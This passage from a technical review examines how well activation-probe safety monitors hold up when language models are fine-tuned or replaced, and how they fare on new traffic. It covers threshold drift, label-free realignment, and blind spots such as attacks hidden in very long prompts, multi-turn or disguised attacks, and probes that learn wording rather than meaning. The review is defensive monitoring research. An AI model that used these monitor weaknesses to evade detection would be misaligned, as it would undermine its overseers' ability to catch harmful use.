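If the old probe's score fell from 0.95 to 0.85 and a new probe reaches 0.948, the new probe has recovered 98% of the loss. Duan found a median recovery of 98.1% across 42 cells, so the loss was almost entirely drift.

Other experiments had similar results, including some that changed the model much more. Tsatsos trained new probes on eight models derived from four base models, and all eight did better than the original probe did on the corresponding base model. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) found that chat training lowered the error of truthfulness probes on OLMo-3, a family of open models, however many labels the probes were trained on. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) fine-tuned models against a harm detector, which could teach a model to hide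 what the detector reads. New linear probes still separated harmful from harmless text almost as well as on the original model. Some later layers became harder to read, but only in runs that retrained the detector during fine-tuning.

Altering a model can erase the signal a probe detects. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) measured the separation between harmful and harmless content in 14 models, including some altered to remove their safety training. Some of these alterations collapsed or rotated the separation, while others left it intact. A company that lets customers fine-tune freely could therefore end up with a variant in which a probe has little left to detect.

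### Realigning a probe without labels

If the information has only moved, an engineer can move it back. Label-free realignment has three steps:

1. Run the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and save both activations for each prompt.
2. Fit a matrix A that turns the new activations into the old ones as closely as possible.
3. Score new traffic with the old probe on A·x in place of x.

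In the toy model, the poison request is at (−1.2, −1.6), and the probe has w = (−0.6, −0.8) and b = −0.5. If fine-tuning rotates every activation by 90 degrees, the request moves to (1.6, −1.2) and its score drops from 1.5 to −0.5, so the probe misses it. The engineer runs some prompts about the weather and cooking through the base and fine-tuned models and finds that activations at (1, 0) have moved to (0, 1), and those at (0, 1) have moved to (−1, 0). These two changes determine A, which rotates the activations back. Applying A returns the poison request to (−1.2, −1.6), where it scores 1.5 again, even though the engineer used no prompts about poison to fit A.

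The matrix adds no computation when the monitor runs. Since w·(A·x) equals (Aᵀw)·x, the engineer can multiply A into the weights once, which here gives new weights of (0.8, −0.6). Each customer variant then has its own probe, but all the probes come from one set of labels.

Duan tested whether an old probe still worked after fine-tuning in 216 cells. The probe was still good enough in 105, and realignment repaired it in the other 111. No cell needed score calibration, a few new labels or full retraining.

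The "all 111" result is weak evidence about the quality of the repairs, because a repair counted as successful if it regained half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC above 0.70. Under the first condition, a probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.75 would pass at 0.85. Read literally, the second condition would pass even a probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.80 and did not improve.

The AUCs after repair are better evidence, and they are close enough to the original AUCs to have met a much stricter criterion. The best label-free repair brought the privacy monitor to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before fine-tuning, and the harmfulness monitor to between 0.954 and 0.958, compared with 0.951. When Duan fitted the matrix on wrongly paired prompts or used a random rotation, the probes got worse, so the repair depends on matching the two models correctly.

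### Predicting which probes will fail

A company with many monitors and customer variants may want to know which to check first. Duan trained models to predict the change in a probe's AUC from facts available before anyone tests the updated model, such as the type of update, the layer, the probe's original accuracy and how far apart the two classes were. Duan compared these models with lookup tables of average damage, for instance for each combination of update, layer and monitor.

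The score was Spearman correlation, which compares the predicted order with the real one and is 1 when they match. For a family of updates missing from the training data, the best predictor scored 0.72 and the best simple table of past failures scored 0.58. When only 30% of the cells could be rechecked, the predictor found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than the alternatives. For a model missing from the training data, the predictor scored only 0.67, against 0.64 for the table. A company releasing a new model would be in this situation, so it would gain little by using the predictor instead of the table.

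### A 35-degree rotation that barely matters

Tsatsos tested probes across a much larger change and found much less damage. The probes were trained on four base models (Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B) and applied unchanged to two successors of each. One was the developer's chat model, and the other was a distilled model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 samples curated with its reasoning model R1.

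The probes were trained on XSTest and tested only on types of prompt left out of training. Moving them to a successor changed the AUC by between −0.011 and +0.027. On OR-Bench, a separate set of harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful, it changed by between −0.015 and +0.053.

The activations had moved a lot. The safety direction, which runs from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt, rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. Directions unrelated to safety, such as the one that tracks whether a prompt starts with "How", rotated by similar amounts under distillation. The size of the rotation didn't predict the change in AUC.

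Some geometry explains why a rotation of 35 degrees does so little. Suppose a probe's scores for safe and unsafe prompts form two bell curves of equal width, and let d be the distance between their centres divided by that width. The difference between a random unsafe score and a random safe one is then also a bell curve, with mean d and width √2. The AUC is the chance that this difference is positive:

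AUC = Φ(d/√2)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Now rotate the safety direction by an angle θ away from the probe. If the two groups form round clouds, their width along the probe stays the same, and the distance between their centres shrinks to d·cos θ. This gives a prediction for the old probe from the AUC of a new probe trained on the successor:

predicted AUC = Φ(cos θ · Φ⁻¹(AUC of new probe))

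For the distilled version of Llama-3.1-8B, the new probe has an AUC of 0.930 and the angle is 35.1 degrees:

1. Φ⁻¹(0.930) = 1.476
2. cos 35.1° = 0.818
3. 1.476 × 0.818 = 1.207
4. Φ(1.207) = 0.886

The old probe's actual AUC was 0.897, slightly better than predicted. Cosines fall slowly at first, so a rotation of 35 degrees removes only 18% of the separation. A rotation of 60 degrees would remove half of it and lower the predicted AUC to 0.77.

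The distilled model was also easier to read than the base model, which partly hid how much the rotation hurt the probe. The probe had an AUC of 0.908 on the base model. If the distilled model had been no easier to read, the same rotation would have lowered the predicted AUC to 0.861.

The old probe did better than the cosine prediction on all four distilled models, possibly because some of the rotation went into directions that don't affect the probe's output. But the difference is within the noise on three of the four, and the chat models don't show this pattern. For Llama's chat version, the cosine prediction is 0.931 and the measured value was 0.925.

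Other tests of whether probes transfer from base to chat models have had mixed results. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) trained probes to predict a base model's answers to questions that its chat version refuses. For many attributes, the same probes also predicted the chat model's answers once it was jailbroken. Das and Fioretto's *NeuroFilter* (2026) found that probes trained on Qwen2.5-7B were less accurate at most layers when moved to its chat version, and recommended retraining them. Mitra's *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) reported only partial transfer in the opposite direction, from a chat model to its base model, but Mitra withdrew support for the paper's experimental results in November 2026 after finding errors in the evaluation code.

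### The ranking survives and the threshold doesn't

The probes in Tsatsos had stable AUCs, but at their default threshold they flagged many harmless prompts that sound harmful. They flagged 29% to 42% of these OR-Bench prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled models. The threshold had already failed to carry over from XSTest to OR-Bench before the models were changed.

AUC can't detect this kind of problem because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a monitor's scores for harmless prompts are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the operator sets the threshold at 2.33 to flag 1% of them. If an update raises every score by 1, the order and the AUC stay the same, but the monitor would now flag 9.2% of harmless prompts.

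Shifts of this size are common. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set the thresholds of probes for harmful prompts so that they flagged 1% of harmless ones. They then applied 16 public model updates without changing the probes or their thresholds. They tested two of the updates on a second dataset as well, for 18 tests in total. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in one. The AUC never changed by more than 0.006, and by Duan's criteria none of the 18 probes was stale.

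The worst case was the step from the Mistral-7B base model to its chat version. The AUC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911, but the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. On 100,000 harmless messages, false alarms would rise from about 1,000 to about 15,000.

The opposite failure, in which a probe misses more of the cases it should flag, is harder to notice. When Mistral's chat model went from version 0.1 to version 0.2, recall fell from 74% to 37%. The false-positive rate also fell, to about a twentieth of its earlier level, which might look like an improvement on its own. The AUC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973.

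The first step of chat training seems to cause most of the damage. In Shire and Kim's first set of updates, the rate at least doubled in eight of the nine tests that started from a base model. In their second set, supervised fine-tuning of the OLMo 2 base model multiplied the rate by almost six. Four later training steps on OLMo 2 and another model left it between 0.78 and 1.06 times its previous value. Part of the OLMo 2 increase may come from the prompt format, since the base model received raw text and the fine-tuned model received a chat template.

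*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern in probe directions for another OLMo model. The base model's probe direction differed from those of the later versions by about 44 degrees at 7 billion parameters and 34 degrees at 32 billion. The later versions' directions were within 4 degrees of one another.

The operator can easily fix the threshold by running a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model and picking the score that 1% of them exceed. With 1,000 stored prompts, Shire and Kim brought the false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine tests of the first set. This doesn't guarantee the old recall. On Mistral, recall was 35% after the fix, compared with 40% before the update. The stored prompts also have to resemble the traffic for which the operator chose the threshold.

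An operator who realigns a probe still has to reset its threshold. Shire and Kim tried fitting the matrix with ridge regression, which allows any linear map but penalises large coefficients, and with Procrustes alignment, which allows only rotations and reflections. The false-positive rate was wrong by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases with ridge regression and in 13 of the 27 with Procrustes.

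The same stored prompts can also be used to test whether an update has changed the false-positive rate. Across all the layers in the first set of updates, counting how many of these prompts the old threshold flags on the new model detected 94% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved. A rule based on the AUC criteria detected 2%.

### Why the studies disagree about AUC

Resetting the threshold can't explain why Duan found large losses in AUC and others found almost none. The idea that LoRA does more damage than full chat training isn't enough to explain the difference either. When Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B with LoRA on three datasets, the median AUC fell by only 0.009.

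| Study | Change to the model | Tokens the probe reads | Layer | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duan | LoRA on chat models | last token of formatted prompt | all six tested | median −0.037 |
| Tsatsos | base to chat or distilled | average of last eight, raw text | best on training data | −0.011 to +0.027 |
| Shire and Kim | mostly base to chat, and chat updates | average over the prompt | best on training data | −0.006 to +0.005 |
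| Shire and Kim | LoRA on a base model | average over the prompt | best on training data | median −0.009 |

The choice of task explains some of the gap. Nearly half of Duan's large drops came from the privacy monitor, and neither of the other studies tested one. The refusal monitor, which used XSTest as Tsatsos did, was the most stable of the four. But the harmfulness monitor had a large drop in at least half of the cells with fine-tuned models, and even XSTest probes can get worse. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 chat models on refusals, and ordinary XSTest probes lost 5 to 10 points of AUC on average across layers.

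The choice of tokens may matter more. In a chat-formatted prompt, the last token comes just before the model's reply, which is what fine-tuning trains. Averaging over many tokens dilutes any change at that position. Two results fit this explanation. When Duan moved the probes from the prompt to the response, the AUC fell by 0.082 instead of 0.030. When Shire and Kim switched from averaging to the last token, the change in AUC for the first OLMo 2 training step went from +0.003 to −0.048. They also reselected the layer for that test, so the tokens may not be the only cause.

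The results also depend on the layer. An operator would use a probe at the layer where it works best, as two of these studies did, but Duan's percentages cover all six layers. In Shire and Kim's first set of updates, the AUC fell by as much as 0.106 at layers other than the best one.

No study has varied these choices one at a time. For now, the evidence suggests that a probe for harmful requests that averages over tokens at a well-chosen layer will usually keep its AUC after fine-tuning, while a privacy probe that reads the last token probably won't.

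The content of the fine-tuning data also affects the threshold. Shire and Kim found that the false-positive rate was typically off by a factor of about 1.6 after 25 steps of LoRA on general instructions, and by a factor of about 10 after 25 steps on a dataset about safe and unsafe replies. Training on the safety dataset moved the activations further, and more of the movement was along the direction the probe reads. A customer who fine-tunes a model to refuse more requests could therefore shift the false-positive rate of the provider's monitor more than a customer who fine-tunes it to write product descriptions.

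### Moving a probe to an unrelated model

A company may also replace its model with one from a different family, where the old probe's coordinates are meaningless. One solution is to give the probe an input that doesn't depend on those coordinates. Bakker and Louizos chose several hundred example prompts as anchors and described each new prompt by the angles between its activation and the anchors' activations. These angles stay the same if an update rotates all the activations together. Probes that used the angles lost less accuracy than ordinary probes after LoRA and QLoRA fine-tuning.

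Probes also worked on some unrelated models when predicting whether a guard model would classify a model's reply as unsafe. On one dataset, the AUC was 0.949 for a probe trained on the same model and 0.864 for one transferred from another model. On a second dataset, the AUCs were 0.875 and 0.836. Results were worse for some newer models outside the original group, down to 0.575 for GPT-OSS-20B, although that figure is very uncertain because few of the replies were unsafe.

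The alternative is to align the two models directly. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) ran 600 neutral sentences through six models from four families and used Procrustes alignment to transfer probes between all 30 ordered pairs. Their best probes used the difference between the average activations of the two classes. On three tasks, these kept 94% to 99.5% of the above-chance AUC of a probe trained on the new model. On XSTest, for example, the transferred probes had an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.98 for probes trained on the new model. This approach also beat Bakker and Louizos's method by 0.11 to 0.19 in AUC.

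Ridge regression and small neural networks reproduced the old activations on neutral sentences more accurately than a rotation did, but the probes performed worse on every task. About 97% of the variation in the neutral sentences lies in a quarter of the directions. Fitting the other directions barely reduces ridge regression's error, so it shrinks the weakest quarter seven times as much as the strongest. But for two of the tasks, 20% and 40% of the probe's weight lies outside the strongest quarter. A rotation preserves those directions because it can't shrink anything. Shrinkage might also explain why ridge regression preserved false-positive rates less well than Procrustes after updates.

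In all of these tasks, the label describes the input, so it stays the same whichever model reads it. Transfer was much worse for sycophancy, where the label depends on whether the model changes its answer to agree with the user. The AUC of an ordinary logistic probe fell from 0.82 on the model it was trained on to 0.62 after transfer. The AUC of the probe based on averages fell from 0.78 to 0.71.

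Much of the problem is that the models behave differently. On prompts where the user's opinion contradicted the model's answer, nearly all of the second probe's loss came from disagreement between the two models' labels. No alignment can fix this, because even a perfectly transferred probe would predict when the old model gives in, and the new model gives in on different prompts. The same problem could arise within one model family if a customer's fine-tuning changes how often the model flatters or deceives.

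Probes that predict behaviour sometimes transfer to a new model. Bakker and Louizos used probes to predict, early in a solution, whether a model would get a mathematics problem right. Their transferred probes reached an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.82 for probes trained on the model being tested. On GPT-OSS-20B, however, the transferred probes were close to chance at 0.52, while a probe trained on that model reached 0.79. An operator would have needed labels from the new model to know which result to expect.

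Few such labels are needed. In Alpman and Altun's tests, the transferred probe matched a new probe trained with at most 4 labels on XSTest, 19 on a dataset of harmless and harmful conversations, 21 on truthfulness and 57 on the difficulty of mathematics problems. Averaging probes from several source models raised the equivalent number of labels to 6 on XSTest and to more than 64 on two of the other tasks. Alpman and Altun recommend retraining whenever the original labelled texts are available, and transferring a probe when the owner has deleted the texts or can't share them.

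## Does a monitor fitted to one kind of traffic work on another?

Whether a monitor works on new traffic depends on how that traffic differs from its training data. On a fixed model, a probe can work well on traffic from a new product but miss nearly every attack when prompts get long. Performance also depends heavily on how varied the training data was and how the probe combines its scores for individual tokens. The threshold is again the weakest part, since a monitor can rank inputs well in a new domain and still flag far too many or too few of them.

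### From one Google product to another

Kramár and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training data had 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation. Some of the harmless prompts were random traffic from one Google product. The harmless test traffic consisted entirely of coding prompts from a different product.

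The change of product did little damage. Depending on their design, the probes flagged between 0.1% and 1.9% of the new traffic. Other changes were much harder. The researchers also tested the probes on four kinds of attack:

- Long prompts hide a request among whole code repositories and run to around 900,000 tokens.
- Multi-turn attacks start innocently and become malicious.
- Known jailbreaks apply published tricks, such as adding a special suffix.
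- Disguised attacks are requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as part of a story.

The table compares five probes with a guard model, which was Gemini 2.5 Flash with a detection prompt:

| Monitor | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Jailbreaks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean over tokens | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
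| Linear probe, peak of running average | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 3.0% | 14.2% |
| Attention probe | 0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% |
| Selected probe | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

The selected probe is the design Kramár and colleagues chose for further experiments. They trained each probe 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data. They also set each threshold on validation data, weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

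### Why averaging hides an attack in a long prompt

Suppose a probe scores every token of an attack at 5 and every other token at −1. A 100-token attack in a 200-token prompt gives an average score of 2, which is easy to detect. In a 900,000-token prompt, the same attack gives an average of −0.999, almost the same as the −1 average of a prompt with no attack.

An attention probe replaces the plain average with a weighted one and learns which tokens to weight more heavily. This helps only to a limited extent, because even if each attack token weighs 100 times as much as an ordinary token, the attack has only about 1% of the total weight in the long prompt.

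The selected probe computes a weighted average over each run of ten consecutive tokens and then takes the highest one:

score = max over all windows of (Σ aⱼ·vⱼ / Σ aⱼ)

Here vⱼ is the score of token j, aⱼ is its weight, and each sum covers the ten tokens in a window. The attack in the example now scores 5 regardless of how much text surrounds it. The probe also passes each activation through a small neural network first, so unlike the probes in the toy model, it isn't linear.

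Taking a maximum can cause false alarms, because a long harmless prompt contains nearly a million windows and a single high score triggers the monitor. Two of the designs that used only the highest-scoring tokens missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% and 82% of the harmless long prompts. Averaging over ten tokens makes a single high-scoring token less likely to trigger the monitor.

Google's AlphaEvolve, which uses a language model to rewrite programs and keeps the best ones, tried about 2,500 probe designs, starting from an attention probe. Its best designs also used peak scores, and the final one did about as well overall as the selected probe.

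### Varied training data, and no overall winner

The new design solves the problem of length but not the others. The selected probe still missed a quarter of the multi-turn attacks and 42% of the disguised attacks. Its training data included only 41 multi-turn attacks and no disguised ones. Kramár and colleagues conclude that a monitor needs both a suitable architecture and varied training data.

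The paper's clearest evidence that training data matters comes from the attention probe. Adding long prompts to its training set cut its miss rate on long attacks from 88% to 1.3% with no design change, although training cost 22 times as much. The paper has no similar comparison for multi-turn or disguised attacks, so we don't know how many more examples those would take.

No monitor did best on every test. The linear probe with the running average missed the fewest multi-turn and disguised attacks in the table, but it also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, compared with 11% for the selected probe and 20% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. (The percentages imply that this test had only 61 conversations, so they are rough.) A company would have to decide which failures its customers can tolerate, and a security firm would probably choose differently from a recipe site.

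When training and deployment traffic match, a company can use a simpler probe. Kramár and colleagues also tested their designs with the base model Gemma 2 9B on public classification datasets about topics such as ethics, truthfulness and news, training and testing each probe on the same dataset. Ordinary attention probes matched the best AlphaEvolve designs, with a median AUC of 0.975. Attention probes that took peak scores reached 0.969, and a logistic regression from earlier work reached 0.944. The special design is therefore useful as protection against a change in traffic, and a company with stable, well-sampled traffic has little reason to use it.

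### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

Kramár and colleagues also built a cascade with two thresholds. The probe clears prompts that score below the lower threshold and flags those that score above the upper one. Prompts in between go to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The cascade sent about 8% of inputs to Flash (about 3%, according to an appendix) and had a lower overall error than either the probe or Flash alone. One version beat Flash at about a fiftieth of the running cost. The error bars overlap for most versions, so the saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy.

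A cascade helps with new traffic only if the probe's score falls in the uncertain range. The linear probe in the example above would score the long attack almost the same as harmless text and clear it, so the language model would never see it. Language models can also fail on new traffic. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model, missed 55% of the long attacks.

### Synthetic training data and real conversations

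A company entering a new domain may have no real examples of what it wants to detect. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) tests whether synthetic examples can substitute for real ones. Its probes detect "high-stakes" conversations, such as requests for medical advice, where a model's answer could have serious consequences.

GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 high-stakes and low-stakes texts in four languages and several tones. In the first versions, a few telling words often gave away whether a text was high-stakes, so the researchers changed the process and removed texts that a classifier could label from how often each word appeared. They then trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B and tested them on six outside datasets, including medical notes, chatbot conversations, tool use and attempts to provoke harmful replies.

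The best probe design had a mean AUC of 0.916 on the six datasets. Probes on two smaller models, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-8B, reached 0.913 and 0.887. A classifier that used only word statistics did much worse, so the probes had learned more than vocabulary.

The guard models in the comparison were Llama and Gemma models that either received a prompt or were fine-tuned on the same synthetic texts. The paper gives two different AUCs for some of them, such as 0.877 and 0.916 for a prompted Llama-3.1-8B, and 0.929 and 0.970 for a prompted Llama-3.3-70B. By either set of figures, the probe at least matched the 8B guard model and scored below the 70B one. The gap was wider at a 1% false-positive rate, where the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best guard model caught 55%.

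Despite their average score, the probes did worse than almost every guard model on posts about mental health. McKenzie and colleagues don't know why. They had not used this dataset or a set of adversarial prompts at all during development, yet on the adversarial prompts the probes beat every guard model except the largest, so the probes' results on unfamiliar data were hard to predict.

These tests were easier than live traffic. GPT-4o labelled both the training texts and the test sets, so the probes only had to reproduce one model's high-stakes labels. McKenzie and colleagues also removed ambiguous conversations and made half of each test set high-stakes.

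Adding 32 labelled conversations from the target dataset raised the mean AUC further, and with more, the probes outperformed the best prompted guard model. The synthetic data still helped when 256 real examples were available. A company could therefore start with a general probe and adapt it as it collects labelled cases from each customer.

### Probes that learned the wording

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found much worse transfer. They trained probes on seven chat models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. The harmless examples came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and the harmful ones from one of two sets of dangerous questions. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same sources. On two unfamiliar sets of harmful prompts, they caught 0% to 31% of HarmBench and 0.4% to 43% of AdvBench.

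These figures are recall at the default threshold, so a bad threshold could explain part of the problem, but it can't explain all of it. When the harmful training examples came from ForbiddenQuestions, the probes on six of the seven models flagged HarmBench's harmful prompts less often than harmless prompts from Dolly, another set of ordinary instructions. On Gemma-3-27B, the probe flagged 10% of the harmless prompts and none of the harmful ones.

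Wang and colleagues suspected that the probes had learned surface patterns, and they looked for these in several ways:

1. They trained a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases. It was 84% to 100% accurate on prompts from its own training sources, close to the probes.
2. They replaced the harmful content of prompts and kept the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts.
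3. They reworded the same harmless prompts. The probes now classified 83% to 100% of them correctly.
4. They tested harmless XSTest prompts that contain alarming words. The probes flagged 40% to 80%.

The naive Bayes result is weaker evidence than it looks. If counting words is enough to pass a test, a probe that responds to harmful meaning would score the same as one that responds only to wording. The bread experiment is more convincing because it changes the meaning while keeping the form.

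The training data may explain most of this. All the harmless examples in a training set came from one source and all the harmful ones from another, so any difference between the sources helped the probe, even one unrelated to harm. Alpaca consists mostly of instructions and the harmful sets mostly of questions. A probe could do well by detecting questions, but it would then miss the harmful prompts in AdvBench, which are instructions.

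When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models themselves were at least 96% accurate on all four datasets tested, including HarmBench and AdvBench. Moving the probe to another layer or using a more complex classifier didn't solve the problem.

This helps explain the disagreement with McKenzie and colleagues. The McKenzie team used more varied training texts, filtered out telltale words, and generated high-stakes and low-stakes situations in pairs of similar length. Their best probes used every token, while Wang and colleagues read only the last one, a design that did consistently poorly in McKenzie's tests. McKenzie and colleagues also report AUC, whereas Wang and colleagues report accuracy at a fixed threshold.

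Both studies suggest that a company wanting to reuse a probe can test its training data by training a word-count classifier on the same data. If the classifier does as well as the probe, the data is too easy to show whether the probe will work elsewhere.

A monitor can work poorly on new traffic even when the subject is the same. Bakker and Louizos trained probes to predict whether a model would solve problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. They then tested the probes on the same model with GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The ordinary probe had an AUC of only 0.63 on GSM8K, while their angle-based probe reached 0.75.

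### Good ranking with the wrong threshold

A high AUC in the new domain doesn't show how much harmless traffic the monitor will flag there. Tsatsos's thresholds, for instance, failed to transfer between XSTest and OR-Bench even when the model stayed the same.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested several jailbreak detectors on four chat models. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a set of instructions people wrote for training models, then applied it to ToxicChat, a collection of real users' prompts. A linear probe flagged 12% to 20% of the harmless ToxicChat prompts. MTK, which compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts, flagged 12% to 27%.

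Real traffic is a better basis for a threshold, but traffic differs between services. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set several monitors to flag 1% of harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On LMSYS-Chat, another public collection, the same monitors flagged 2.0% to 3.6%.

The false-alarm rate can vary even more between specialised customers. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a probe on more than a million labelled passages from sessions with AI agents. They set its thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a deliberately difficult validation set. With those thresholds, the probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions and 5.73% of 750 harmless requests about cybersecurity. A security firm using this probe would therefore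 see a false-alarm rate about ten times that of a software company.

Guard models have this problem too. Kimi K3, one of the language models that Alfano and colleagues used for comparison, flagged 0.03% of the coding sessions and 2.93% of the security requests. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a guardrail that compares texts for similarity flagged none of the 192 harmless replies used to set its threshold. On 192 new harmless replies from different templates and sources, it flagged 8% for one model and 36% for another.

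### Resetting the threshold on a customer's harmless traffic

An operator can correct a monitor's false-positive rate on new traffic using only harmless inputs, as after a model update. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (2026) uses this approach for security software, where harmless samples are plentiful and new attacks are hard to collect and label.

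Suppose a monitor's scores for harmless messages in general traffic follow a bell curve with a mean of 0, and its scores for harmful ones follow a bell curve with a mean of 3. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless messages and catches 75% of harmful ones.

A new customer's harmless messages have a mean score of 1.5, and the old threshold flags about 20% of them. To fix this, the operator checks that 1,000 of the customer's messages are harmless, scores them, and raises the threshold to about 3.83, where only ten score above it.

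The monitor now flags about 100 harmless messages in every 10,000. How much harm it catches depends on something the operator hasn't measured:

| | Harmful messages also score 1.5 higher | Harmful messages score as before |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for this customer | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Recall at the old threshold | 99% | 75% |
| Recall at the new threshold | 75% | 20% |

In the first case, the customer might write in a style that raises every score, and resetting the threshold restores the original performance. In the second, the customer might be a security firm whose legitimate work resembles an attack. The harmless scores are identical in both cases, so the operator would choose the same threshold and see the same drop in false alarms. The operator would need labelled harmful examples from the new context to find out that, in the second case, the monitor now misses four attacks in five.

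A larger sample also makes the false-positive rate more predictable. With 1,000 messages, the actual rate will usually be between about 0.5% and 1.8%. With 10,000, it will usually be between 0.8% and 1.2%. A larger sample does not improve recall, though. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* proves a limit on the false-positive rate of a threshold set in this way, but notes that the proof does not limit missed harm.

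The sample must also be free of attacks. If 20 of the 1,000 messages were unnoticed, high-scoring attacks, the new threshold would be higher than half of their scores. Shire and Kim found that every repair they tried lost recall when its reference prompts were poisoned.

Real detectors behave much like the second case. When Tehabsim and colleagues reset the detectors' thresholds using real users' prompts, false-positive rates returned to roughly 5%. But the linear probe's average recall across twelve kinds of jailbreak fell from 95% to 71% on Llama-2 and from 77% to 40% on Vicuna, another chat model. At a stricter false-positive rate of 1%, no detector that read a model's internals caught more than 42% of jailbreaks on average, even though some had AUCs above 0.95.

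Average recall can hide a failure on one kind of attack. On Llama-2, MTK had an AUC of 0.94 for a jailbreak that combines a fixed template with an optimised suffix, but it caught only 11% of these attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. Nearly all the attacks scored just below the first threshold, so lowering it slightly was enough to catch the rest.

Changing the reference prompts can help with failures that a new threshold can't fix. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 harmful reference prompts with examples in the style of this jailbreak and reset the threshold. On Llama-3, recall for the jailbreak rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average recall for the other eleven kinds fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the same change lowered recall for the jailbreak from 44% to 32% and average recall for the others from 47% to 10%. An operator who adds examples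 to catch one customer's attacks therefore has to retest the monitor on other customers' attacks.

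## What does training a tool for a single domain gain?

A detector trained on one kind of harm usually beats a general detector on that harm, but adding the same examples to a shared detector's training data can produce much of the same gain. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained for one domain reconstruct a model's activations on that domain's text much better than general SAEs, but so far this hasn't made them better detectors than a plain probe, which needs no SAE.

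### Why a general SAE misses rare concepts

An SAE has a fixed number of features, and training uses them where they reduce reconstruction error most. Leaving out a concept adds roughly its frequency times its squared strength to the average error. Suppose a common word appears in 1 token in 100 at strength 1, and a rare disease appears in 1 token in a million at strength 3. Leaving out the word adds 0.01 to the error, and leaving out the disease adds 0.000009, about a thousand times less. In medical text, where the disease might appear in 1 token in 1,000, leaving it out would add 0.009, so a feature for the disease would reduce the error almost as much as one for the common word.

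In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four sparse autoencoder (SAE) designs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. The most common features appeared in about 1 activation in 16 and the rarest in about 1 in 300,000. Each SAE had 3,200 features, enough to represent every true one. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%, almost all of them among the most common. A larger dictionary therefore doesn't guarantee that an SAE will learn rare concepts. Rarity isn't the only obstacle, since three designs found almost none of the features even when all were equally common. The other design found nearly all of them.

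Real SAEs have similar gaps. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites an example from Anthropic: Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but its 34-million-feature SAE had features for only about 60% of them.

### SAEs trained only on medical text

O'Neill and colleagues responded by training SAEs only on medical text: about 195,000 questions with answers, or 50 million tokens, mostly from one collection of entrance exam questions. The SAEs were trained on activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and had between 16,384 and about a million features. On medical text, the medical SAEs explained 15–20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope SAEs of the same size and recovered more of the loss.

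The medical SAEs' features also looked more useful than Gemma Scope's. The paper's examples from the medical SAEs include features for taste sensations, infectious mononucleosis and femur fractures, while its examples from Gemma Scope include features for the word "often", forms of "get", and the articles "a" and "an".

The SAEs were also tested for missed features. If an SAE misses a feature, that feature's signal stays in the reconstruction error, where a linear map from the original activation can predict it. Such maps predicted the medical SAEs' errors less well, which suggests that these SAEs had missed fewer features.

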